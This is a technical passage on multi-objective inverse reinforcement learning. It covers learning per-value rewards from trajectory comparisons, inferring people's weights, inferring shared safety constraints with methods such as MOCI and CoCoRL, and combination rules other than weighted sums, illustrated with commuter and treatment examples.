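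If a model lacks a module for something that influences behavior, that influence shows up in the weights of the other modules. The students steered round obstacles even when told only to follow the path, so a model without an obstacle module would probably have given the path a lower weight. Zhang and colleagues also tracked where the students looked, and close to half of the glances fell on something other than the path, the targets or the obstacles. Since three modules reproduced the routes well, the researchers suspect that anything else the students were looking for had little effect on where they walked.

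## Learning each named objective first and the weights second

Modular IRL needs someone to define a reward for each objective before the learner looks for weights. People can often name their objectives without being able to define rewards for them. A fire chief may want crews to act professionally and save lives, but have no formula for how unprofessional it is to enter a burning flat without equipment. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask only for the names of the objectives, which they call values, and learn the rest in two steps. First, they learn a reward for each value from comparisons of trajectories on that value alone. Then they infer a person's weights from that person's own trajectories.

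The comparisons provide evidence about how to separate the objectives, which behaviour does not. A reward that mixed time and fuel might explain every trip a driver makes, but it would mispredict some comparisons in which people judge trips on fuel alone.

### Learning a reward for each name

The first step could instead be to ask people to drive as efficiently as possible and apply IRL to their trips, but this would not show how the actions they never choose compare with each other. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example with a single state and three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. If people who pursue one value always choose *a*, any reward that ranks *a* highest fits their choices, whether or not it ranks *b* above *c*.

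When people combine values, the ranking of the options below the best one matters, because a good compromise may not be the best option on any single value. The commuter's country road comes second on both time and fuel. Someone who cares only about time takes the city route, and someone who cares only about fuel takes the motorway, so neither shows how good the country road is.

Experts therefore compare pairs of trajectories, one value at a time. If *A*(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ on the value in question, the score for τ against τ′ is

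$$y=\frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)}+e^{A(\tau')}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model (1952). It usually gives the probability that someone will prefer τ, but here *y* is a fixed score for how much better τ is. A score of 0.5 means the two are equally good, and a score near 1 means τ is much better. The city route scores 0.57 against the motorway on efficiency, where it is 0.3 better, and 0.31 on sustainability, where it is 0.8 worse.

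For each value, a neural network assigns a reward to every state and action. Adding these up along two trajectories and applying the same formula gives a predicted score *p*. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over the set *D* of scored pairs:

$$L=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(\tau,\tau',y)\in D}\big[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

Each pair's contribution is smallest when *p* = *y*. If the network first rates the two routes as equally efficient, *p* is 0.5. This is below 0.57, so training raises the city's total relative to the motorway's until it is 0.3 higher.

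Each score gives the size of a difference as well as its direction, because log(*y*/(1 − *y*)) equals *A*(τ) − *A*(τ′). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, a network that fully minimises the loss recovers every trajectory's total up to one shared constant, which doesn't affect choices between trajectories. This guarantee covers only the compared trajectories, but if the reward is a weighted sum of *p* features, comparing *p* + 1 well-chosen trajectories is enough to recover it everywhere.

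Asking only which trip is better gives much less information per answer. The answers would rank the commuter's three routes on time and on fuel, but wouldn't show whether the country road's fuel use is closer to the city's or the motorway's, which determines whether a commuter should take the country road.

Comparisons can also reveal reward shaping if they include trips that end in different places. In the bridge example, the true reward is 2 for taking road A and stopping at the bridge, and 3 for taking A and then C to the office. With the shaped rewards, these totals are 5 and 3. Both versions give the same total for every complete trip to the office, but going on to the office is better under the true rewards, while stopping at the bridge is better under the shaped ones. A single comparison of these two trips can therefore distinguish the versions.

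Few people could say that one route is better than another by exactly 0.57. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could instead rate each trajectory on a scale, and the ratings would replace *A* in the formula. In their experiments, a program calculated exact scores from the true rewards, so they didn't test how well step one works with human ratings.

### Inferring one person's weights

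The second step is maximum-entropy IRL, with the learned reward vector **r**(*s*, *a*) in place of hand-chosen features. The program starts from arbitrary weights *w*. In each round, it works out how someone with those weights would act, then moves the weights by a step size η times the difference between the person's return vector and the predicted one:

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\sum_{s,a}\big(N(s,a)-N_w(s,a)\big)\,\mathbf r(s,a)$$

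Here *N* is the number of times the person takes each action in each state, and *N_w* is the number that the current weights predict.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both steps in two simulations. Firefighters simulates a fire in a high-rise building, with 1,200 states and seven actions. Its two values are professionalism (good firefighting practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs). Evacuating people always scores well on proximity, but it scores lower on professionalism as the fire gets fiercer. In Roadworld, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments and care about sustainability (fuel), comfort and efficiency (time).

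For each value, the learner received 10,000 scored pairs of trajectories in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. In a test on 1,000 random pairs, weighted sums of the learned rewards ranked the trajectories in the same order as the true rewards at least 98.7% of the time in Firefighters, for every set of weights tested, and 100% of the time in Roadworld. Roadworld was an easy test because the network's only inputs were each segment's fuel, comfort and time costs. To learn the sustainability reward, it only had to identify which input was fuel.

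In Firefighters, the second step recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within 0.002, even with the imperfect rewards from step one. Changing the weights clearly affected behaviour. A firefighter with all the weight on proximity averaged totals of 3.51 for proximity and 4.26 for professionalism, while one with all the weight on professionalism averaged 2.91 and 4.89.

The Roadworld weights were less accurate. The table shows four of the ten simulated drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

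| True weights | Learned weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |

The second driver doesn't care about fuel, but the learner gave sustainability 15% of the weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this error to the correlation between time and fuel. The learned policies still reproduced every driver's routes exactly, apart from ties.

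The drivers' routes give some information about how much a driver values comfort, but almost none about how the driver trades fuel against time. The last three drivers in the table all gave comfort a third of the weight and split the rest very differently, yet their average returns were nearly the same. The driver who ignored fuel averaged −6.80 on sustainability, −8.99 on comfort and −4.82 on efficiency, and the driver with equal weights had the same averages to two decimal places. The driver who ignored time averaged −6.77, −9.06 and −4.81.

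Correlation may not be the only cause of the error. The Roadworld drivers always took the best route, while the firefighters sometimes made worse choices, with exactly the probabilities that the learner's model assumed. Those occasional worse choices give more information about the weights than always choosing the best route does. Because the two experiments differ in both correlation and how the demonstrators chose, they don't show how much of the error came from each.

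Both experiments also made the second step easier than it would be in practice. The researchers computed the exact frequencies from each demonstrator's true policy instead of counting actions in a sample of trajectories, which would have added sampling error.

### Learning the values of a whole society

Fitting each person separately is wasteful if many people have similar priorities. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) learns one reward vector for everyone, groups people with similar weights, and produces a policy for each group.

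Here, each person compares pairs of trajectories on every value separately and also says which trajectory they prefer overall. The weights therefore come from these comparisons rather than from demonstrations. The answers are also simpler than in the earlier method, because people say only better, worse or equal and don't score how much better or worse.

The program sorts people by expectation-maximisation, but assigns each person entirely to the group whose weights best predict their overall preferences. It then adjusts the shared rewards and the groups' weights to fit the answers better. Three measures describe the result:

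- Coherence is the proportion of comparisons on a single value that the shared reward gets right, averaged over people.
- Representativeness is the same proportion for overall preferences, using the weights of each person's group.
- Conciseness is the proportion of pairs on which the two most similar groups disagree. If it is near zero, at least one group is probably unnecessary.

The program aims for high representativeness and conciseness, but gives priority to coherence. If coherence on a value such as safety falls below its previous best, the program increases the penalty for errors on that value. Without this priority, the "safety" reward could stop measuring safety and become whatever mixture of values best predicts overall preferences.

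Meanwhile, a single network learns to act well for any weights given as input, and a group's policy is this network run with that group's weights. As the network improves, people compare trajectories it has recently produced, so the comparisons keep covering the situations that the policies reach.

The researchers tested this on a smaller version of Firefighters, with 15 simulated people who shared five sets of weights, and on a driving task called Multivalued Car, with 28 people and 14 sets of weights. The car's values are achievement (reaching the destination), safety and comfort. They compared the society method with two others. One learned rewards and groups from a fixed set of comparisons and only then trained policies. The other, from *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses a teacher who compares trajectories under stated weights. For example, the teacher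 might have to say which trip is better for someone who gives safety 30% of the weight. In the society method, people only answer questions about their own priorities.

The last row for each task gives the maximum utility loss, which is the most anyone would lose, whatever their weights, by having to use one of the groups' policies instead of the best reference policy.

| Task and measure | Fixed comparisons | Stated weights | Society method |
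|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Firefighters: coherence on professionalism | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.967 |
| Firefighters: maximum utility loss | 46.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Car: representativeness | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Car: coherence on comfort | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Car: maximum utility loss | 18.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The fixed-comparison results in Firefighters show that a reward can rank recorded trajectories well and still be unsafe to optimise, which is a risk for any two-step method. The learned rewards predicted over 90% of overall preferences correctly, yet the policies trained on them were useless. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour with a high reward, so it tends to find situations that the reward overrates, including ones that no comparison covered.

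The society method also had problems. On average, only 47.1% of its groups' policies in Firefighters were exactly Pareto-optimal, although the others were close to optimal. It usually found four groups in Firefighters instead of five, and between four and six in the car task. Sometimes two groups had the same policy. In these tasks, people with different weights may want nearly the same behaviour, so the missing groups may not matter much.

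The number of questions is a bigger obstacle. In Firefighters, 11 of the 15 people each compared 300 pairs of trajectories every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. That comes to about 88,000 pairs per person, each judged overall and on both values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would have to use far fewer, and choosing the most informative comparisons could help.

### Other ways to find the weights

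Once each objective has a reward, other methods can estimate the weights. *Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Ikenaga and Arai, 2024) estimates them from a sequence of decisions and uses them to rank Pareto-optimal policies for a decision-maker who cannot state the weights directly. Ikenaga and Arai's 2018 version closely follows Abbeel and Ng's procedure, so every guess at the weights requires a new round of reinforcement learning.

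*Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2023) presents dynamic weight-based preference inference (DWPI), which does the slow training in advance. The method first trains an agent that can act well for any weights. It then runs the agent with many different weights and records the return vector each time. A second network learns to infer the weights from the return vector. After this training, the method can infer a new demonstrator's weights in less than a second.

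One test was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine chooses between ten treasures and the richer ones take longer to reach. Each treasure is the best choice for a known range of weights. DWPI's estimate was in the right range for all ten treasures, and the 2018 method's was for eight. But the richest treasure is the best choice for any treasure weight from 0.51 to 1, and DWPI's estimate was 0.75, the middle of that range. A network trained to minimise squared error gives the average of the weights that could have produced the demonstration. Someone who gives treasure a weight of 0.55 and someone who gives it 0.95 would both get an estimate of 0.75, and the output would not show how wide the range is.

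DWPI also made a clear mistake in Item Gathering, where an agent collects coloured objects alongside another agent that seeks only the red ones. For a cooperative demonstrator, DWPI estimated the weight on collecting red objects as 0.07, when the true weight was 0.30. It also gave almost the same weights to all three demonstrators that accepted the other agent's success. Lu and colleagues used the first-stage agent as the demonstrator throughout, so even these results come from demonstrators that behave just like the training examples.

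*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) also starts with an agent that accepts any weights, but then picks the weights that make the demonstrator's individual actions most probable:

$$\hat w=\arg\max_{w}\sum_{(s,a)}\log\pi(a\mid s,w)$$

This uses information that return totals leave out. A driver who drives past the turning for a faster road reveals something about the weight they put on time, but the total for the trip doesn't show that they could have taken it.

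### Errors that carry over from the first step

All of these methods treat the rewards as correct. Suppose the people who compared trips on efficiency let fuel influence them a little, so that the learned "efficiency" reward is 80% time and 20% fuel. For a commuter who weighs time against fuel at 2 to 1,

$$2\,r_{\text{time}}+r_{\text{fuel}}=2.5\,(0.8\,r_{\text{time}}+0.2\,r_{\text{fuel}})+0.5\,r_{\text{fuel}}$$

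The second step would find weights of 2.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 5 to 1. The combined reward is still right, so the error can't be detected from the fit. The hurried driver, whose true ratio is 5 to 1, would need a negative weight on fuel. Methods that require non-negative weights can't represent that driver and would probably set the fuel weight to zero, which would imply that the driver doesn't care about fuel.

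Misjudging the differences between routes causes another kind of error. Suppose step one puts the fuel gap between the city and the motorway at 0.6 instead of 0.8. The learner then infers that a commuter who takes the motorway weighs time against fuel at less than 2 to 1, when the true limit is 8 to 3, so it wrongly rules out a ratio of 2.5 to 1.

If the rewards badly overrate some unfamiliar road, trained policies may take it under almost any weights. Ikenaga and Arai's 2018 procedure would give some warning, because no guessed weights would match the demonstrator's return vector. Maximum-entropy IRL would also leave a visible gap between the observed and predicted actions, but DWPI would return weights as usual. The only imperfect behaviour in its training examples is wasted time steps, which don't prepare it for errors in the rewards.

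### Missing values, disputed meanings and units

The two-step approach assumes that the list of values is complete. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave the list to a separate process, such as interviews or text analysis, and assume that other factors influence people only to break ties between options their values rank equally. Lu (2023), in *Preference Inference from Demonstration in Multi-objective Multi-agent Decision Making*, likewise assumes that a near-optimal demonstrator's average returns depend only on the environment and the demonstrator's preferences over the listed objectives. But suppose the motorway has a toll, and a commuter who weighs time and fuel equally takes the city route to avoid it. A learner given only time and fuel as objectives would infer that the commuter gives time at least 8/3 times the weight of fuel. One could check for such omissions by fitting an unrestricted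 reward to the same trips. If it predicts new trips much better than any weighted sum of the listed values, the list is probably incomplete.

This approach also requires people to mean the same thing by each name. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of fairness, which to some people means balanced give and take and to others an equal share of the work. With a single fairness reward for everyone, differences in what people mean by fairness would appear in the second step as differences in how much weight they give it.

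Coherence reflects both disagreement between people and learning errors. All 28 people in the car task had exactly the same idea of comfort, yet coherence on comfort was only 0.748. A more direct test of agreement would give several people the same pairs of trips, because if two people give opposite answers about which trip is more comfortable, no shared reward can be right for both.

Finally, a weight means little unless we know the scale of its objective. In Roadworld, the researchers divided each cost by that of the most expensive path, to put the three values on similar scales. If a new road made the slowest path twice as slow, every other trip's time cost would halve on this scale, and the weight on time would have to double. A driver who weighed time against fuel at 2 to 1 would now do so at 4 to 1, with the same preferences as before. Human ratings have the same problem, since one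 point on a five-point efficiency scale may not represent the same amount of time as one point on a ten-point scale.

Comparisons between people do not depend on the units, as long as both people's ratios use the same learned rewards. If one driver's ratio of time to fuel is 2 to 1 and another's is 1 to 1, the first is willing to burn twice as much extra fuel as the second to save a minute. The claim that the first driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability is much harder to justify.

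## Inferring shared constraints alongside personal objectives

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on another, so saving enough time would justify any amount of extra fuel or driving on the pavement. Some goals don't allow such trade-offs. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that not hitting pedestrians is more naturally a hard constraint than a penalty to weigh against other rewards. Constraints can also be physical, such as the limit an engine puts on acceleration. Drivers who weigh time and fuel differently can still share all of these constraints.

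Suppose a steep road to work is open only to buses. It would give a car returns of (−1.5, −2.2) for time and fuel, compared with (−1.8, −2.0) for the city route and (−2.1, −1.2) for the motorway. A commuter who prefers the city route to the motorway must weight time to fuel at a ratio above 8 to 3. But anyone with those weights would do better on the bus road, which beats the city route at any ratio above 2 to 3. A ban on the bus road is therefore needed to explain this commuter's trips, because no weights on time and fuel can do so alone. Motorway trips are weaker evidence of a ban, because a commuter whose ratio is below 5 to 3 would choose the motorway even if the bus road were open.

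Demonstrators with different aims are therefore useful, because they have reasons to enter different places. If they all avoid a place that several of them would have benefited from entering, it is probably forbidden. Alternatively, they may all dislike something about it that is missing from the learner's list of objectives.

Most methods for inferring constraints assume that the demonstrator's reward is known. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, generate trajectories that score better than the demonstrated ones and infer that these must violate some constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, take a similar approach with a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and their main setting also assumes a known reward. When the reward is unknown, the learner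 has to infer the reward weights to tell which alternatives would have been better, but the weights it infers depend on which alternatives it assumes were allowed.

### Adding forbidden states to the mixture model

Shah and colleagues' method, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), estimates both together. It assumes *K* groups of demonstrators, each with its own weights θ*ₖ*, and one set *C* of forbidden states for everyone. The probability that someone in group *k* produces trajectory ζ is

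$$P(\zeta\mid C,\theta_k)=\frac{e^{\theta_k\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(C,\theta_k)}\ \text{ if } \zeta \text{ avoids } C,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where *Z* now adds up only the trajectories that avoid *C*. With ρ*ₖ* as the groups' shares, the program tries to maximise the log-likelihood of the whole unlabelled log:

$$L=\sum_{i}\log\sum_{k}\rho_k\,P(\zeta_i\mid C,\theta_k)$$

The program updates the shares and weights by expectation-maximisation, then chooses constraints from the states that no demonstrator visited. It calculates how much forbidding each of these states would raise *L*, forbids the one that would raise it most, and repeats until none of the remaining states would raise the log-likelihood per trajectory by more than a threshold.

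Forbidding a state raises *L* by removing trajectories that the model predicted but nobody took. Suppose the hurried driver has weights of (5, 1), the thrifty driver has weights of (1, 1), and both choose among the city route, the motorway, the bus road and the old detour, which has returns of (−2.2, −2.1). The hurried driver always took the city route, the thrifty driver always took the motorway, and the program assigns each trip to the right driver with certainty. Forbidding the bus road raises the probability of the hurried driver's choice from 19% to 62%, and of the thrifty driver's from 38% to 51%. If each made half the trips, the average gain in log-likelihood is 0.74. Forbidding the detour as well raises the two probabilities to 67% and 62%, a further gain of 0.14. A threshold of 0.5 would forbid only the bus road, but a threshold of 0.1 would also forbid the detour, even though it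 is legal and just a bad route.

Only the threshold keeps MOCI from forbidding too many states. Forbidding an unvisited state can never make any group's trajectories less probable, so merely requiring every group's likelihood to improve would reject almost no constraints. MOCI extends Scobee and Sastry's method for a single known reward. They point out that without some restriction, the best-fitting answer is to forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do. They also show that when constraints are added one at a time, the set chosen after any number of steps removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

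### Tests on grids and on people

Shah and colleagues' main demonstration uses the 20 shuffled trajectories from two walkers, one preferring grass and the other rock, crossing a 6 × 6 grid with impassable water tiles. MOCI marked the water tiles as forbidden and recovered each walker's preferred terrain. It also marked several safe tiles as forbidden, including a plain one near the top right, because neither walker had stepped on them.

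On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI inferred constraints more accurately than two earlier methods. The mean squared error between the true and inferred constraints was 0.027 for MOCI, 0.25 for a descendant of Scobee and Sastry's method, and 0.36 for the method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which uses a neural network to represent the constraint.

It would be natural to credit the sorting of walkers into groups, since neither of the other methods does this. But Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI with a single group on mixed demonstrations, 50 times:

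| Measure | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Share of forbidden tiles found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Share of tiles marked forbidden that really were | 85.7% | 86.9% |

The differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. Most of MOCI's advantage over the earlier methods therefore probably comes from something else, perhaps learning the reward instead of taking it as given. A single compromise reward may be enough to find water that both walkers avoid, even though it describes neither walker. Even with two groups, about one in eight of the tiles that MOCI marked as forbidden was safe.

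Scobee and Sastry tested their method on sixteen volunteers, who walked to a fixed goal past an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares. The program had already learned a reward from walks across the same floor without the obstacle, so it could attribute the change in routes to a constraint. Few natural recordings include such a comparison. The program found the obstacle but missed some of its squares and wrongly forbade three squares outside it.

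More varied goals reduce the false alarms. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) had a simulated four-legged robot cross a maze to ten different goals, with a known reward for each. A network trained on one goal inferred walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning constraints separately for each goal and combining them afterwards also failed, but training on all ten together recovered the maze approximately. Their theorem for exactly identifying a general limit on average costs requires as many distinct optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, or 180 for a grid of 36 tiles and five actions, and the constraint must limit the reward each demonstrator can earn. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery unnecessary, because the constraint only has to be right where a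 learner has some reason to go.

One could also ask for demonstrations of trips missing from the data. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that chooses start and goal points so that the next demonstration will reduce uncertainty about the constraint.

### Building a safe set without inferring rewards

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid inferring the rewards at all. Their method, CoCoRL, asks which new behaviour is certain to be safe if all the demonstrated behaviour was. The limits apply to averages over a policy's trips, so a policy might be allowed to exceed the speed limit up to 20% of the time. Each limit *j* has the form

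$$\phi_j\cdot\mu(\pi)\le\xi_j$$

where μ(π) is the policy's vector of feature expectations, and the cost weights φ*ⱼ* and threshold ξ*ⱼ* are unknown. If two policies both satisfy this, so does a policy that follows the first with probability *p* and the second otherwise:

$$\phi_j\cdot\big(p\,\mu(\pi_1)+(1-p)\,\mu(\pi_2)\big)=p\,\phi_j\cdot\mu(\pi_1)+(1-p)\,\phi_j\cdot\mu(\pi_2)\le\xi_j$$

The argument works for every limit at once, however many there are and whatever the drivers wanted.

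In a driving example, the two features are the percentage of time spent speeding and the percentage spent too close to the car in front, each with a true limit of 20%. Three drivers have averages of (0, 0), (20, 0) and (0, 20). Mixtures of the three fill a triangle, and every point in it is safe, including (10, 10), which no driver demonstrated. The program treats the triangle's edges as limits and looks for the best policy within them for each new task.

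A policy at (20, 20) is outside the triangle, although the true limits allow it. The three drivers' behaviour fits equally well with a rule that the two percentages must not total more than 20, which (20, 20) would break. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the set, some constraints fit all the demonstrations but forbid that policy, so the set can't grow without further assumptions or data. If a fourth driver demonstrated (20, 20), the triangle would become the full square.

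Safe demonstrations alone cannot prove that any behaviour is unsafe. Lindner and colleagues show that some behaviours must be unsafe if each driver also maximised a reward within the constraints, and that reward is a weighted sum of the same features and ranks at least two of the demonstrated behaviours differently. The driver at (20, 20) would then have gained by going above 20% on both features, so the constraints must forbid that. Whether a policy at (25, 5) is safe remains undetermined.

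The convexity argument depends heavily on the features. If one driver passes a parked lorry on the left and another passes it on the right, a mixture of the two passes on each side some of the time. But if the only feature is the car's average sideways position, driving down the middle, into the lorry, has the same feature value as a mixture. Avoiding the lorry can't be written as a limit on that feature, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

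Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on a simulated four-way junction. The drivers wanted to turn left, turn right or go straight on, and had different preferences about speed and heading. They all shared four upper limits: speeding in 20% of steps, driving too close in 20%, leaving the road in 10% and colliding in 5%. One test used the same kinds of task as the demonstrations, another switched from turning to going straight on, and a third switched from defensive to aggressive traffic.

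Every policy the program found inside the safe set respected the limits in all three tests. With about 200 demonstrations, the policies also achieved high returns. With fewer, the program sometimes found no policy inside the set and had the car stand still before the junction, which is safe but yields no return. Policies from ordinary IRL usually avoided crashes but broke the speed and distance limits, and broke them more often when the task changed.

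CoCoRL's switch to going straight on depended on which features it was given. For simplicity, the researchers gave it only the four that the limits concerned, which in effect specified which differences between trips were irrelevant to safety. If "went straight on" had been a fifth feature, every demonstration would have scored zero on it, and the safe set would have excluded the new task. Lindner and colleagues note that the method can use all the features but then needs more, and more varied, demonstrations.

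### How the two methods go wrong

MOCI allows anything unless there is strong reason to forbid it, while CoCoRL forbids anything the demonstrations don't prove safe. When the country road opens, MOCI would allow it, since no past trip could have used it. If each road were a feature, CoCoRL would forbid it, because no mixture of city and motorway trips includes the country road.

MOCI can therefore rule out safe places that no demonstrator happened to visit, and fail to rule out dangerous places where the model predicted few visits anyway. In Scobee and Sastry's grid test, one forbidden action went undetected because no one heading for the goal would have wanted to take it, so the error matters little unless the goal changes.

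If its assumptions hold, CoCoRL errs only by being too cautious, but that caution can seriously hurt performance. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to mixtures of past behaviour can't generalise and may do very badly on a new task. The junction test only partly answers this objection, because the car's success in going straight on depended on somebody having picked suitable features. Standing still may be an acceptable fallback for a car, but a doctor can also harm a patient by doing nothing.

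Both methods assume that every demonstration obeys the constraints. If even one driver takes the bus road, MOCI drops that road from its list of candidate constraints, and if even one drives recklessly, CoCoRL enlarges its safe set for everyone.

### When a constraint differs from a large penalty

In a single fixed task, a hard constraint and a large enough penalty usually predict the same behaviour. In the maximum-entropy model, a penalty of 10 points makes a trajectory about 22,000 times less likely, so an ordinary log of demonstrations could not show whether the trajectory was penalised or forbidden.

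A ban and a penalty can explain the same demonstrations but predict different behavior when the task changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the shortest path earns 10 points and the second shortest earns 9, but the demonstrator always takes the second. Either a ban on the shortest path or a penalty of 1.5 points for using it would explain this choice. If the second path's reward later falls to 8, the ban still rules out the shortest path, but with the penalty the shortest path would be the better choice, because it still earns 8.5.

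A fixed penalty can also fail when the limit is on an average. Lindner and colleagues prove this with two actions, such as taking one of two roads past a school, where each road may carry at most half of a driver's trips. One driver is indifferent between the roads and another prefers the second by one point, but both must split their trips evenly. The first driver will only remain willing to do so if any shared penalty is the same on both roads, but then the second driver would always take the second road, exceeding its limit.

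Kim and colleagues escape this result by scaling the penalty separately for each task. A charge of one point on the second road, multiplied by 0 for the first driver and 1 for the second, makes both drivers indifferent. (They still have to split their trips evenly, which indifference allows but doesn't require.) Algorithms for planning under constraints find the multiplier λ by raising it while the policy's average cost *J* is above the limit ξ and lowering it otherwise:

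$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J(\pi)-\xi)\big)$$

where η is the step size. In these algorithms a constraint acts as a penalty whose size adjusts to the task, whereas ordinary IRL learns one size and keeps it. Lindner and colleagues suspect that this is why their IRL policies broke the limits more often after the switch to going straight on. A penalty can also do damage by making a policy too cautious. In a realistic highway simulation, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a method that added penalties directly to the reward had the fewest violations but drove much less effectively.

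A constraint also differs from giving one goal strict priority over the others. A constraint that limits speeding to 20% of the time gives a driver no reason to speed less than that, while a driver who put avoiding speeding strictly first would keep reducing it towards zero.

Behaviour can help show which of these a driver has, but if the driver never uses the bus road, it gives only a lower bound on the penalty. The hurried driver's weights make the bus road 1.3 points better than the city route, so avoiding it shows that any penalty is at least 1.3 points. If roadworks slow the other routes until the bus road is 4 points better, and the driver still avoids it, the bound rises to 4. However often this happened, it would not prove that the driver would never use the road. A single trip along it to the hospital would show that the penalty is finite, and MOCI, which recognises only absolute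 bans, would then treat the bus road as open to everyone.

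## Combining objectives by rules other than a weighted sum

A doctor can choose between three treatments, whose return vectors for effectiveness and comfort are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Each treatment gives the same result every time. All three are Pareto-optimal, since moving from any one to another improves one goal and worsens the other. With weight *w* on effectiveness and 1 − *w* on comfort, they score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no weights select the third treatment. Yet plenty of doctors would choose it, because it is the only one that scores above zero on both goals. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that weighted sums miss every solution in a concave region of the Pareto front, where the front bends inwards.

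Fitting a weighted sum to this doctor's choices still produces weights. If the weights can't be negative, maximum-entropy IRL fits best when both are zero, which suggests a doctor who cares about neither goal and picks at random. If negative weights are allowed, a weight of −1 on each goal makes the third treatment the best, with a score of −8 against −10 for the others. These weights imply that the doctor wants treatments to be ineffective and uncomfortable, so the learner would recommend a treatment that scored (0, 0).

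The doctor could also toss a coin between the first two treatments. This gives (5, 5) on average, which beats the third treatment's (4, 4) on both goals. So if random policies are allowed and only expected totals matter, the third treatment is no longer Pareto-optimal. More generally, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, explain that the expected returns of all policies, including random ones, form a convex polytope (a shape with flat sides and no dents) whose corners come from deterministic policies. Every Pareto-optimal policy is then best for some weights. But equal weights give the first treatment, the second treatment and the coin toss 5 points each, so they don't explain why a doctor would toss a coin instead of just choosing one of those treatments.

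### Expected totals and single outcomes

A patient might well object to the coin toss, because each patient gets either an effective treatment with no comfort or a comfortable one with no effect, and nobody receives the average result of (5, 5).

The objection depends on where we apply the combination rule *u*. Let **G** be the vector of totals in one episode, meaning one complete trajectory, such as one patient's course of treatment. The rule can apply to the expected totals or to each episode's outcome:

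$$u\big(\mathbb E[\mathbf G]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb E\big[u(\mathbf G)\big]$$

Papers call the first the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return. The two can disagree, for example when *u* is the smaller of the two totals:

| Policy | Possible outcomes | Rule applied to expected totals | Average of the rule over outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third treatment | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
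| Coin toss | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) also uses medical treatment to illustrate the second criterion, because patients care about their own outcome, not the average. Expected totals suit goals that build up over many episodes, such as a delivery firm's fuel bill. A commuter may have both kinds of goal, wanting low fuel use over the month but needing to be on time every day.

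*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes another option, which is to apply the rule to the reward vector at each step and add up the results. Suppose one treatment gives (5, 0) in its first week and (0, 5) in its second, while another gives (2, 2) in both. If the rule is to take the smaller value, the treatments score 5 and 4 when it is applied to their totals, but 0 and 4 when it is applied each week and the results are added. Applying the rule at each step makes sense when a combination is bad at the moment it happens, such as driving too fast while too close to the car in front.

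With a weighted sum, all three versions give the same result. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that when the rule is non-linear, combining the objectives before averaging can give a different result from combining them afterward, so a learner inferring such a rule must also find out what the demonstrator applies it to.

A non-linear rule can also make the best action depend on the past. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a point on one objective and a point on another. If the agent wants to make the smaller total as large as possible, its choice may depend on which total is currently smaller, and the state doesn't show that. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) describes a standard remedy for a single reward, which is to include the running total in the state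 and give the whole reward at the end by applying *u* to the final total. The result is an ordinary MDP, but with many more states.

### Strict priorities, thresholds and the worst-off objective

Write μᵢ(π) for policy π's expected total on objective *i*. Under strict priority, also called a lexicographic ordering, a policy π beats π′ if it does better on the first objective where they differ:

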